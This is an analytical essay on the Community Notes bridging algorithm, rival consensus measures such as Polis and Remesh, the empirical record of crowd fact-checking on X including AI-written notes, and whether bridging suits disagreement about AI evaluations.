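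The system fits the model twice. It first drops notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes, then fits the model and gives each note a provisional label. Next it removes raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time or whose own notes had done badly. In the pilot, this removed about half of the raters. The system then fits the model again on the remaining ratings to assign the final labels.

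### What the penalties do

The fitting procedure minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for each parameter that differs from zero. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept (the overall mean, the leniencies and the note intercepts) and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor. Because the coefficient for intercepts is five times as large, the procedure favours explaining a rating by viewpoint over explaining it by the note's general appeal.

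The difference between the penalties matters most when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose five raters all sit at +1 on the viewpoint line and give a note the top rating of 1, with the overall mean and rater leniency at zero. The model predicts each rating by adding the note's intercept to its factor, so any pair of values that adds up to about 1 fits the ratings. With equal penalties, both would be about 0.50, and an intercept that high is enough for publication. With the actual penalties, the intercept is about 0.17 and the factor about 0.83. If a sixth rater, at −1, also gives the note a 1, a large factor no longer fits the ratings and the intercept rises to about 0.96.

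Wojcik and colleagues chose this asymmetry because they thought publishing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. It also compensates for sparse data, since the median note in the pilot had only four ratings.

Penalties also pull a rater's factor towards zero when the rater has a short record, so the model treats newcomers as neutral. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) call this both a strength and a vulnerability in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. It keeps a few early ratings from placing someone at an extreme, but it also makes a partisan with a new account look neutral, and neutral raters' approval counts most.

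### A worked example

The effect of the viewpoint term is easiest to see in an example without penalties. Eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have a viewpoint of −1. All ten are equally lenient and, for simplicity, can give any rating between 0 and 1. The eight give statement A a rating of 1.0, and the two give it 0.2. All ten give statement C a rating of 0.8.

A has the higher plain average, at (8 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.84 against 0.80 for C. The model instead fits a straight line to each statement's ratings and takes the line's height at zero on the viewpoint scale. A's line passes through 1.0 at +1 and 0.2 at −1, so its slope is 0.4 and its height at zero is 0.60. C's line is flat at 0.80, so C ranks higher. Before applying the 0.40 threshold, the model subtracts the same overall mean from both heights, which does not change their order.

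Goyal and colleagues describe this calculation as averaging the ratings after the model has removed the viewpoint part from each. For A, the eight ratings of 1.0 each lose 0.4 and the two ratings of 0.2 each gain 0.4, so all ten become 0.6.

Each camp's average counts for half of the midpoint, however many members the camp has. One of the two raters at −1 therefore has as much influence as four of the eight at +1. This protects a small camp from being outvoted, but it also lets a careless or dishonest rater in that camp do more damage.

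The example puts zero halfway between the camps, but the ratings alone cannot justify that choice. If everyone moves down the line by 0.6, the eight sit at +0.4 and the two at −1.6. The lines fit just as well, but A's height at zero is now 0.84, the same as its plain average, and A wins again. In the full model, the penalties determine where zero goes. The penalty on note intercepts favours the halfway point if equally good notes lean both ways in equal numbers, while the penalty on rater factors pulls zero towards the average rater. How well the rule protects a small camp therefore depends on the mix of notes and raters as well as on the formula.

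### Polis and the product of approval rates

Polis, an online platform that informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing, uses a simpler measure. Participants post comments and vote on whether they agree with other people's. As Blair, de Raaij and colleagues explain in *The Structure of Bridging*, Polis estimates the missing votes, places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and groups those who are close together. A comment's score is the product of its approval rates in the groups. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, usually uses groups fixed in advance and takes the lowest approval rate as the score.

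These measures apply to the same example if each rating is treated as the share of a camp that approves of the statement. The table adds a statement, B, that 55% of each camp approves of.

| Statement | Camp of eight | Camp of two | Plain average | Midpoint | Product (Polis) | Minimum (Remesh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
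| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

All three bridging measures put C first, but they disagree about A and B. The midpoint ranks the divisive statement A above the lukewarm B because enthusiasm in one camp can make up for hostility in the other. Community Notes partly corrects for this by limiting how large a note's factor can be, although a note with A's slope of 0.4 would still pass. With a product, a statement scores zero if any group rejects it outright, however much everyone else likes it.

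The product can also rank a comment with uneven support above one with even support, which few people would expect. In an example from Blair and colleagues, 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them approve a comment. If 60% of each group approves, the product is 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group approve but only 30 in the large group do, the product rises to 0.43. The midpoint also ranks the second comment higher, at 0.71 against 0.60. Remesh's minimum ranks the evenly supported comment higher.

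Blair and colleagues mainly object that both platforms rely on a single division of the participants, which may miss other important ones. To score a comment x, they propose splitting people into those who approved another comment y and those who did not, measuring how well x did on each side, and averaging the results over every other comment y. In one of their small examples, half of y's approvers and three quarters of the rest approve x, so x scores 3/8 on that split if the two rates are multiplied, as Polis does. On real votes, their measures were less sensitive to missing data than Polis's.

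Any of these measures could rank statements about an AI evaluation. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a paper on work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that the mathematics of the Community Notes model is the same whether people vote "agree" or "helpful".

### Changing how much each rater counts

The standard model is fitted with equal weight on every rater who passes the filter, and two groups have proposed changing that. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to how X judges its raters. Since September 2022, people have earned and kept the right to write notes partly by giving ratings that match a note's eventual outcome, which gives them a reason to guess the outcome instead of saying what they think.

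Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency. They fit the model once and record how far each rating falls from its prediction. They then average the squares of these gaps for each rater and fit the model again, weighting each rater by one divided by that average. Someone whose ratings typically miss the prediction by 0.1 gets nine times the weight of someone who misses by 0.3. A person who always sides with the minority camp can keep full influence, because the viewpoint term already predicts those ratings. In predicting the following week's ratings, this method had a median error 28% lower than the standard model's and a mean error about 6% lower.

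Goyal and colleagues think this kind of weighting gives influence to the wrong raters. A pure partisan who never considers a note's merits is very predictable, and so is someone who rates every note helpful. A thoughtful rater whose opinions do not fit on a single spectrum is harder to predict and would lose influence. Goyal and colleagues computed consistency scores of this type from Community Notes data and found that the scores rose sharply as raters' viewpoints became more extreme. A model can predict partisans very well by giving them more influence, so better prediction of ratings does not answer this objection.

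Their own model multiplies the note intercept, i_n, by a new number for each rater, ρ_u, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow the note intercepts after the model removes the effects of leniency and viewpoint. If ρ_u is 1 for everyone, the result is the standard model. Raters whose remaining ratings look like noise get a value nearer zero. In a fit to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the median rater's weight hardly changed, while the bottom 1% counted for less than half as much as before. On heavily rated notes, the new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy.

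"Accuracy" here means closeness to the score the same model gave the note later, with more ratings. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this test would not detect a model that converges quickly on a wrong answer, so they also ran simulations in which they knew each note's true quality. With 30% bad raters, the new model's error was about a quarter lower. But the simulations assumed that good raters respond to true quality, and whether real raters do so is the point in dispute.

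### From agreement to truth

Many people treat agreement across camps as a sign that a statement is right. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, for example, calls such consensus "a signal of quality and neutrality". We can use likelihood ratios to tell when agreement is evidence that a statement is right.

If two camps each approve 80% of true statements and 30% of false ones, and their mistakes are independent, both approve 64% of true statements and 9% of false ones. Joint approval then multiplies the odds that a statement is true by about 7. It is stronger evidence when the camps' mistakes are partisan. Suppose every false statement favors one camp, which approves it 55% of the time, while the other approves it 5% of the time. If half of the false statements favor each camp, each still approves 30% of them overall, but both approve the same one less than 3% of the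 time. With joint approval of true statements still at 64%, the multiplier rises to about 23. This is the best case for bridging, because hostility between the camps makes their agreement more informative.

If the two camps read the same sources and approve exactly the same statements, the second camp's approval adds nothing and the ratio is only 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.7. All three figures also depend on both camps recognising most true statements. A camp that doesn't know the relevant facts may approve true statements no more often than false ones, and its agreement is then little evidence that a statement is true.

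Formal results depend on similar conditions. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that majority votes are more accurate in larger groups if the members are competent and independent. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of raters and notes grow, the Community Notes model recovers each note's true helpfulness if people report their own impressions honestly and their errors are independent. The proof also assumes that the raters' average position on the viewpoint line is known in advance, which fixes where zero lies. If people adjust their ratings towards the outcome they expect, the estimate is wrong for at least some notes. "Helpfulness" in this theorem means the intercept in the equation, so the proof shows that the model can recover a shared impression, but not that the impression is accurate.

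If both camps make the same mistake about a note, it affects the note's intercept, because differences in viewpoint don't explain it. For example, the answers to a biology test might have leaked into a model's training data without either camp knowing. A note saying that the model had outscored specialists would then seem useful to both camps and score well.

The proposed weights would not necessarily help, even if one rater did know about the leak. If a virologist's ratings usually fall within 0.1 of the prediction, but miss it by 0.9 on the one note in ten that the virologist rejects for an error both camps have missed, Alimohammadi and colleagues' rule would give the virologist only a ninth of the weight of someone who always misses by 0.1. Goyal and colleagues' ρ would also fall, because those rejections would go against the note intercepts. Both methods can protect a rater whose dissent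 follows the viewpoint line, but neither can distinguish special knowledge from noise.

Bridging also fails when a correct statement offends one camp. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a rumour about the votes for Spencer Pratt, a candidate. County records contradicted it, the Associated Press had explained how its results feed worked, and a federal prosecutor who looked into it found nothing. Raters still reached no consensus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude from their 13-country data that the system "fails by design" on the most polarising content. Wojcik and colleagues had foreseen that Community Notes might work well only on trivial topics, although they reported good notes on contentious political and health questions in the pilot.

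Statements about AI evaluations could have the same problem. One accurate statement is that the Active Site trial is strong evidence against a fivefold effect from the chatbots of mid-2025. People worried about catastrophe might rate it poorly because it sounds dismissive, giving it the same ratings as statement A. Another accurate statement is that the trial was small and newer models may do better, which could easily get the same ratings as statement C. Bridging would then choose the second statement, which is less informative about the trial's results.

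A high bridging score is better evidence that a statement is true than a low score is that it is false. Agreement between camps that usually make opposite mistakes is some reason to believe a statement, but a low score may mean that the statement is false, that it is true but unwelcome, or that few people from one side have rated it.

### The designers' reply

The designers of Community Notes can answer that they never meant the rule to decide what is true. X presents notes as context for posts that might mislead, and Birdwatch said in 2022 that the method made this context more likely to be "helpful to wide audiences" (Poynter, 2022). Wojcik and colleagues state that notes have no guaranteed minimum accuracy.

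This describes the equation fairly, and selecting for broad appeal is useful. A correct note in a sneering tone may not persuade anyone who needs it, and among equally accurate notes the rule can pick the one that puts off the fewest people. For a disputed AI evaluation, it could find a description of the test and its result that both camps would accept as a starting point for debating what the result means.

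But Wojcik and colleagues also wanted notes to be "objectively informative", and the reply is less convincing for this goal. They showed people posts with and without notes and asked whether they agreed with the post's main claim. They counted a note as informative if it lowered agreement with a claim that contributors had flagged as potentially misleading. A false note that persuaded its readers would also have passed this test.

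## What crowd fact-checking has shown in use

X publishes the code, notes and ratings behind Community Notes, so outside researchers can check how the system performs. The notes shown on posts have done well in limited expert checking, and they slow the spread of the posts they correct. But most notes never appear on posts, and those that do usually come after much of the audience has already seen the post.

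### Accuracy

In 2024 Matthew Allen and colleagues published an expert audit of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in the medical journal JAMA. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, say it found the notes "typically of good quality". Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite the audit more cautiously, as a sign that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some domains.

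Vaccines suit this kind of system because the medical literature is large. A volunteer can link to an authoritative source, and an expert can check whether the note agrees with it. By contrast, the only report on a new AI evaluation may come from the company that ran it. An audit of published notes also can't count the correct notes that the system held back.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which volunteers and professional fact-checkers often reached the same verdict on a post. This agreement may be weaker in technical fields. *Two Fault Lines* cites a study in which a crowd's credibility ratings tracked those of journalism experts more closely than those of science experts.

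Raters seem to reward good sources. In another study that *Two Fault Lines* cites, notes that linked to an outside source had 2.33 times the odds of being judged helpful, while notes that linked to highly biased sources on either side did worse. Mohammadi and colleagues found links in about 80% of English-language notes, but the three most cited sites were X, Wikipedia and YouTube, where quality varies widely.

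Some of the notes' accuracy comes from professional fact-checkers. Stewart and colleagues cite a count in which at least 5% of English notes, and 7% of the published ones, linked to a professional fact-check, but Razuvayevskaya and colleagues attribute a figure of around 33% to the same research. The Spanish foundation Maldita found that 12% of notes citing a professional fact-check were published, compared with 8.3% of all proposed notes. Counting links probably understates how much notes depend on fact-checkers, because a volunteer can learn from a fact-check and then cite its sources instead.

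The supply of such work could shrink. Meta, a major funder of fact-checking organisations, announced in January 2025 that it would end its US partnerships with them. In an industry survey that Stewart and colleagues cite, 30% of organisations expected to produce less as a result, and 8% thought they might close.

### The switch from majority rule

On 28 February 2022 the system stopped judging notes by their share of favourable ratings and adopted the bridging model. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. The researchers drew 80 notes at random from each period and asked people recruited online whether each one was helpful, to find out whether notes had improved. Each note received ten judgements, for a total of 1,600.

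Notes from after the switch had an average helpfulness score of 28.8, compared with 15.5 for earlier notes. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). A gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time even if helpfulness had not changed. With only 80 notes from each period, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The study also did not test whether bridging chooses better among the notes that people write, which is the main purpose of the new rule. The researchers sampled notes regardless of whether the system had rated them helpful. A direct test would apply both rules to the same pool of notes and have experts compare the accuracy of the two selections.

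The evidence was clearer that contributors changed how they treated one another. A measure of how neatly approvals and rejections divided them into two hostile groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative relationships between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. So people rejected each other's notes more often, but less along partisan lines. The pattern also held among people active in both periods, so newcomers cannot fully explain it.

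The researchers suggest that the extra rejections occurred because contributors trying to match a note's eventual outcome find it easier to spot one obvious flaw than to verify that the note's sources support it. The study had no comparison group, so other changes on the platform may also have contributed.

### Coverage and delay

Two figures often used to summarise the record of Community Notes come from Mohammadi and colleagues, who analysed the programme's first four years, up to January 2025. They found that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever received one with helpful status, and that a note took about 26 hours to appear. The rate for individual notes was lower, at 8.3%, because a post can attract several notes and needs only one to succeed. Another 87.7% of notes stayed in the category "needs more ratings".

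Later data point to somewhat lower coverage. Using X's records in July 2025, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 134,060 of 1,275,069 posts (10.5%) had a published note. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024. Another figure in circulation, that 91% of posts never show a note, comes from *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which also reports that 12.5% do have a helpful note. These two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must be wrong or use a different definition.

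These percentages all exclude misleading posts that nobody wrote a note on, so the system's coverage of all misleading posts must be lower.

A note can go unpublished because too few people rate it or because its raters disagree, and the headline figures don't separate these causes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found disagreement on 69% of posts with more than one note, with some notes calling the post misleading and others saying it was not. The most active 10% of writers produced 58% of the notes. Mohammadi and colleagues found that many posts had a large number of notes but none published, and they suggest that competing notes may split the available ratings. For a specialised subject like AI evaluations, a shortage of qualified raters could keep notes unpublished even where the camps agree.

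Mohammadi and colleagues describe the 26-hour figure as the delay between a note's creation and its helpful status, which leaves out the time before anyone writes the note. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* cites them but gives the figure as the time from the original post. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, measured the whole delay from the post, as did Razuvayevskaya and colleagues.

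| Study | Interval | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Note written to helpful status | 26 hours | – |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Note written to helpful status | 21.7 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Post to first helpful note | 65.7 hours | 15.3 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | Post to display of note | 62.9 hours | 18.1 hours |

The means are much higher than the medians because some notes arrive many days late. A typical published note appears 15 to 18 hours after the post, but Chuai and colleagues found that posts with displayed notes had, on average, received half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours.

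Faster rating alone would not close this gap. For health-related posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Even if raters had agreed instantly, the typical health note would have come too late for the busiest period. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission from ISD, a non-profit that studies online disinformation, adds that false claims can spread faster than notes during natural disasters and outbreaks of political violence. Arguments about an AI evaluation often last for months, so a day's delay would matter much less.

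### Notes that lose their status

X recalculates a note's score as ratings come in, and normally locks the note's status two weeks after it was written. Until then, a published note can disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status.

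The researchers looked at who rated notes before and after X displayed them. They used people's past ratings to estimate how similar each rater's views were to the note writer's. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note was displayed, with more support from people who had views like the writer's and more rejections from people with opposing views. Their counterfactual analysis suggests that this polarisation, particularly the rejections from opponents, contributed substantially to notes disappearing. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by influential accounts or left-leaning authors.

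Some of these reversals may be corrections, since later raters can catch mistakes that earlier ones missed. But a new factual objection should persuade at least some people on the writer's side, and the two sides' ratings moved in opposite directions. Agreement among the first raters is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a larger group will accept a note after it attracts attention. The reversals also mean that coverage is lower than 13.55%, because that figure includes posts whose only helpful note later disappeared.

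### Effects on readers

To measure a note's effect on a post, researchers have to estimate how the post would have spread without it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) does this with synthetic controls. For each post with a note, the method builds a weighted mix of other posts whose engagement closely matches the real post's until the note appears. The difference in engagement after that is the estimated effect of the note. In data on about 40,000 posts with proposed notes, the researchers estimated that an attached note cut later reposts by 46.1% and likes by 44.1%, with a smaller effect on views.

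Chuai and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to study how notes affect reposts. They paired each post that had a displayed note with a post without one that was similar in topic, tone and the author's following. They used the time the note was displayed as the cutoff for both posts, and compared how much reposting of each changed after it. Notes reduced reposts by 61.2% over the next 12 hours. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth.

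The two studies' estimates are closer when compared over the same months. The synthetic-control estimate covers March to June 2023, and for those four months Chuai and colleagues' method gave reductions of 45.6% to 55.2%. Their overall average is higher because they also studied later months, when notes had a larger effect.

Neither study could assign notes at random, so something other than the notes may explain part of the effect. For example, a news story debunking a claim may persuade raters to approve a note and also persuade other people to stop sharing the post. Checking that the two groups had similar trends before the note would not reveal this. Twitter's own experiment during the pilot is somewhat reassuring. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, people who saw notes in that test were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts. This figure is lower, but it describes individual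 readers' choices, whereas a drop in reposts also reduces how many people see the post later.

Delay removes most of the benefit of notes. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced a post's total reposts over its first 36 hours by an average of 14.9%. They estimated that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. A note added after 24 hours made no statistically significant difference to the total.

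The 14.9% is an average for posts that showed a note. If only 13.55% of annotated posts ever show one, and those posts are about as popular as the rest, the reduction across all annotated posts is roughly 2%. The true figure could be higher, because popular posts may be more likely to show a note, but the system has a much smaller effect on misinformation as a whole than on the posts it reaches.

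People can stop sharing a claim without changing their minds about it. Chuai and colleagues found that notes raised the odds that an author would delete a post by 94.3%. Researchers at the University of Rochester attribute such deletions mainly to authors' fear for their reputations. There is also some evidence that crowd fact-checks affect belief. *Trust the crowd* (2026), an experiment with claims about homelessness, found that they reduced people's confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert fact-checks did. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that people across the political spectrum appear to trust notes, including some whose own posts have received one.

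A note can reduce the spread of a claim while the discussion under the post becomes more hostile. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which anger in the replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0% after a note appeared, with larger effects on political posts.

### Manipulation and bias

A small group could get a bad note published if its members' ratings looked like agreement between people who usually disagree. *Gaming Consensus*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on historical data from X. It found that coordinated users could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings. In unusual cases, a "not helpful" rating could raise a note's score.

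The researchers have since added protections against this kind of false consensus to X's algorithm. They analysed only the core model, without the separate defences that platforms use against abuse and organised groups. The 10.7% is therefore better evidence of a weakness in this form of bridging than of how easily someone could manipulate X today. Anyone who used the core model alone to rank statements about AI risk would need to add defences, especially if companies had money at stake in the result.

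Blocking a good note may be easier than publishing a bad one, because a note needs support from both sides and opponents only have to withhold theirs. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong and colleagues ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. Mohammadi and colleagues report that in these simulations even a small fraction of low-quality raters could keep helpful notes from being published. This result depends on the simulations' assumptions about how people rate, but the disappearance of real notes after opponents see them suggests that something similar happens on the platform.

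Honest disagreement can keep notes from being shown, just as an attack can. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analyse all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025 and again blame the design for the neglect of polarising content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of the accurate notes it examined on misleading claims about the 2024 US election never reached ordinary users.

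Contributors' choice of which posts to note may also be biased. Posts by Republicans receive notes more often than posts by Democrats. This could mean that contributors are biased, that Republicans post more misinformation, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of notes alone. The most prolific note writer in Mohammadi and colleagues' data wrote repeatedly about cryptocurrency and linked only to one antivirus company's website. The researchers could not tell whether the account was automated, though its activity was consistent with automation. Even if its notes were correct, they would have given one commercial website a great deal of exposure.

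Nearly all of this evidence comes from X. Meta based its Community Notes on X's and uses the same kind of bridging model, so its system probably has the same weaknesses. But coverage and speed also depend on how many people volunteer and what they choose to rate. There is little public evidence about either on Meta's platforms, so X's figures are a poor basis for predicting Meta's results.

### Notes written by AI

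In late 2025 X began letting AI accounts propose notes, which human contributors rate as they do any other note. The R Street Institute counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in its study of the period up to March 2026. In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which people write with AI assistance (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X for three months. It searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether there was enough to justify a note, and wrote 1,614 notes. The researchers compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. X labelled the AI notes, so raters could tell them from the human ones.

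Human notes were published more often than AI notes (18.02% against 13.07%). But X showed the AI writer a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The AI notes ended up with a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average score (0.21 against 0.18). They were also slightly more likely to pass the threshold, but that difference was not statistically significant.

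On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters were more likely to describe the AI's language as neutral and its sources as good. The AI's advantage was larger for posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest that their system does best where there are established authorities to cite. Their study measured what raters thought of the notes, and no experts checked whether the notes were true.

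De and colleagues used AI to combine volunteers' notes that had not won enough support. For each post, a language model wrote 100 candidate notes based on those notes. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicted how a simulated jury of raters would respond to each candidate, and the Community Notes formula turned the predictions into scores. The system then discarded candidates that expressed opinions, used slanted language or introduced new links, and picked the highest-scoring one left.

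In an experiment with 100 posts, people preferred the system's note to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. They also rated it more helpful than a plain AI summary in 61.5% of comparisons. Both the system's note and the summary drew on the same existing notes, so choosing wording that a mixed jury was likely to approve made a difference by itself. The system's filters checked tone, length and links, but not whether the original notes were correct.

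## Whether bridging fits disagreement about AI

Bridging rewards agreement across the divide that shows up most clearly in past ratings, which on X is between left and right. A statement about an AI evaluation could therefore win approval from both the left and the right but from only one side of the debate about AI. How much this matters depends on whether the two divides coincide, and on whether the model could detect a second divide if its designers allowed for one.

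### The test for a second axis

X's engineers use one viewpoint number per rater "to avoid overfitting", though they expect to add more as the data grow. In September 2026 Andreas Andreou and Michael Sirivianos of the Cyprus University of Technology published *Two Fault Lines*, which examines whether one number is enough. They took X's public data from June 2026, dropped notes and raters with too few ratings, as X does, and refitted the basic equation to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. They kept X's penalties but gave every rater and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one.

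Extra viewpoint numbers make it easier for a model to match ratings it has already seen, so Andreou and Sirivianos hid 2% of the ratings and checked how well the model predicted those. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint numbers, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second number reduced the error by about a quarter as much as the first, and the third made almost no difference. These figures come from a smaller release with 55.7 million ratings, because X had replaced the June file before the pair could finish. The second number also helped in their earlier comparison of zero, one and two numbers on the June data.

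They then shuffled the ratings at random, which removes any real viewpoints from the data. The second number no longer improved the predictions, but it still accounted for half of the variation in the notes' fitted positions. A large share of the variation therefore doesn't by itself show that a second axis is real.

A second axis might also only reflect a note's topic. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos excluded all notes on COVID and Ukraine and estimated each rater's position from eight other topics. They then held those positions fixed, used half of the COVID ratings to place the COVID notes, and predicted the other half. They did the same for Ukraine. Adding the second axis cut the error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis did for either topic. So people's ratings of notes about guns or elections help predict how they will rate a note about vaccines,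 even after accounting for their position on the main axis.

The meaning of the second axis is much less certain. Immigration, elections and climate divide raters strongly on the first axis, which fits reading it as left against right. Notes about Ukraine and COVID are furthest from the centre on the second axis, while notes about immigration and cryptocurrency are close to it. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets, but nobody asked the raters whom they trust. The second axis in the COVID and Ukraine test correlated only weakly with the second axis of the main fit, and equally weakly with the first, so the two second axes may not measure the same thing. Some of the pattern may be regional or linguistic, and differences in raters' leniency and in how extreme their politics are also explain a little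 of it.

### Notes that cross politics but split on trust

Andreou and Sirivianos examined what happens to notes that divide people only on the second axis. They took the 20% of notes that divided raters least on the first axis, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them into five equal groups by distance from the centre of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest the centre and 11.7% of those in the group furthest from it.

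The minimum of 100 ratings matters because notes that split people on the second axis also attract fewer ratings, and a note needs ratings to be published. Across all notes, the published share falls from 45.8% to 2.7% as that split grows, a seventeenfold difference. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, the difference is about sixfold.

The note intercept, which decides publication, is low for these notes in both the one-axis and two-axis fits. If X added a second axis and kept its present rule, most of them would still go unpublished. The study therefore does not support the conclusion that X is suppressing good notes because its model is too simple. Some of the notes may be less helpful. The one-axis fit does lose the information that people at one end of the second axis like them, and makes them look like notes with mediocre appeal that hardly divide anyone.

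X could use that information to make today's rule stricter, by requiring agreement across both divides, or looser, by accepting agreement across either one. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open. For AI evaluations, the stricter rule would be better only if people actually disagree about AI along the second divide, which the study does not test.

### What the AI category contains

The study's publication rate for notes on AI and technology looks encouraging at first. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted about a fifth of the notes into ten topics. In the table, "spread" means a note's average distance from the centre of the left–right axis.

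| Topic | Share published | Left–right spread |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |
| All notes | 10.85% | 0.39 |

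X published notes on AI and technology at twice the overall rate. But a computer assigned the topics by keyword, and the keywords for this one were "artificial intelligence", "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "deepfake" and "AI", so a note that reads "This video is AI-generated" counts. People of any politics can often check a claim that narrow, but their agreement on it is not evidence of whether they would agree on what a virology benchmark shows.

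The sorting also put some notes about AI under other topics. Each note went to the first topic whose keywords it matched, and AI came last. A note about an AI bill in Congress went under elections because "Congress" was an elections keyword.

X could have published notes on AI risk at almost any rate without it showing in the category's average. Suppose 5% of the category's 42,665 notes concern AI risk. If X published only 5% of those and 22.6% of the others, the average would still be 21.7%.

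Sorting a random sample of 400 notes by hand would show what share are about fake images, to within about five percentage points. If only a handful concerned AI risk, a researcher could search the full set for words such as "bioweapon" or "benchmark" and calculate a publication rate for those notes alone. X's data are public, so the study would be inexpensive.

### Party and AI risk

Until recently, AI was an unusually nonpartisan subject in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey about 16 possible harms, with 403 people recruited online in October 2025. Political leanings did not predict how worried people were overall, though conservatives were slightly less worried about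 inequality and discrimination.

Polls from 2026 mostly show a gap between left and right. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) finds that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so in late September 2026.

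One recent survey, however, found almost no gap between the parties. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in July that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats saw AI as a risk to society, and called it a relatively nonpartisan issue. This conflicts with YouGov's result less than it seems to, because the Wisconsin figures count everyone who considers AI at least somewhat risky. About five in six people in each party do, which leaves little room for a partisan difference. YouGov's question about very serious risks separates people who are alarmed from those who are mildly uneasy, which is closer to what people argue about when they read an evaluation.

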